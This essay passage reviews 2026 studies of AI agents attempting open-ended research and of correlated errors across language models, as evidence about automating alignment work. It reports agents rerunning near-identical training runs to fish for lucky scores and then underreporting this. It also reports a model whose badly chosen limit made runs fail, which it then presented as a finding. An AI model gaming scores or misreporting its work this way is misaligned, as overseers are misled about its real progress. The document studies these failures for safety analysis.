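The plan assumes that AI agents can become good at research whose quality nobody can measure automatically. In 2026, AI systems were solving famous problems in mathematics but did much worse at this kind of research.

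Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, one about the personas language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

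The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, but the authors clearly rejected both papers. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1. The agents came up with sensible ideas, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. In the study of personas, the agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring but settled on an approach after five. Each agent finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

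The agents' AI reviewers also recognised many of the problems that the human experts later identified. In fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting a paper. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. This gives Christiano's side some support, because the reviewers seemed better at criticising research than the agents were at doing it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

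Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with it. They also report that their collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgement or became stuck on their first ideas. Experts can apparently disagree about which ability was missing even when they have complete logs of a failure.

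An agent can fail even when it gets a score. In the test mentioned earlier, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method comparable to a recent human one, and the better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and could measure its own progress (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Claude Fable 5 wrote that some of its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned these repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report did not mention its own.

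Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better, but still did not match it. Missing feedback doesn't explain this failure well, because the models could measure their results and some had probably been trained on the method already. They seem to have lacked some of the ability needed to carry it out. Their misleading reports are also a warning about alignment proxies, since a researcher who looked only at the scores would have overestimated the models' progress.

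Epoch AI has also tested models on its own everyday work, with staff grading the output by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 results, the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. The models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

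A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, so a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short on real work.

AI systems fail at open-ended research, which lacks feedback, but the lack of feedback is confounded with other possible causes. Developers train models most heavily where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. Hong and colleagues add that benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on those benchmarks. A model may therefore be worse at judging research because it has had less useful practice, because judging research is harder, or because benchmarks make its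 general ability look greater than it is.

The same problem affected the comparison of grain inspectors with psychiatrists. With AI, researchers could run a better experiment by training only one of two copies of the same model on thousands of research projects that experts had graded. If that copy improved greatly on new projects, lack of practice was probably the main cause of the original weakness. The copy might also have learned to write whatever experts like, so the researchers would need to test it on some projects whose correct results they knew but had withheld from the model.

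### When AI models agree

As models improve, they may give the same answers to questions about alignment. That would look like the agreement the limited-ability explanation predicts, but it would be weak evidence that the answers were right, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If mistakes were independent, a majority vote among 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right 95% of the time.

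On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. Someone who could recognise that answer would have got almost every question right, but counting votes did not reveal it. People choosing among gifted researchers would have the same problem.

Some of this overlap comes from questions with one tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounted for this when comparing 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, it estimated how often both would give the same wrong answer by chance, based on how often each was wrong and how strongly other models tended toward the same mistake on each question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible overlap, the pairs averaged about 0.14.

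Using different kinds of models may make their mistakes more independent. The score was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the pairs whose writing differed most, though even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than chance would produce. Tieman and Markou did not change any of the models, so they could not show that making two models more different would have this effect.

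Models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model from Google and one from the company Writer that had no publicly known connection. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99.8% of the time.

The same paper reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, which makes the limited-ability explanation's main prediction hard to test with AI. If more capable models agree more about alignment, they may all understand the question, or they may misunderstand it in more similar ways. These measurements also all come from questions with known answers. Nobody can measure how often models share mistakes about superintelligence, but the overlap could be larger there because they have probably learned from many of the same writings on the subject.

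Asking another model to judge the answers may not help, because it may favour the answer it would have given. Researchers can partly avoid these problems by testing models on questions whose answers only the researchers know, as Carlsmith suggests. If more capable models agree more on those questions and are also right more often, their agreement on similar questions deserves more trust. It would still be hard to know whether a question about superintelligence was similar enough. A new test that both sides of a dispute had accepted in advance would be much easier to recognise, because people wouldn't first have to decide which models to believe.
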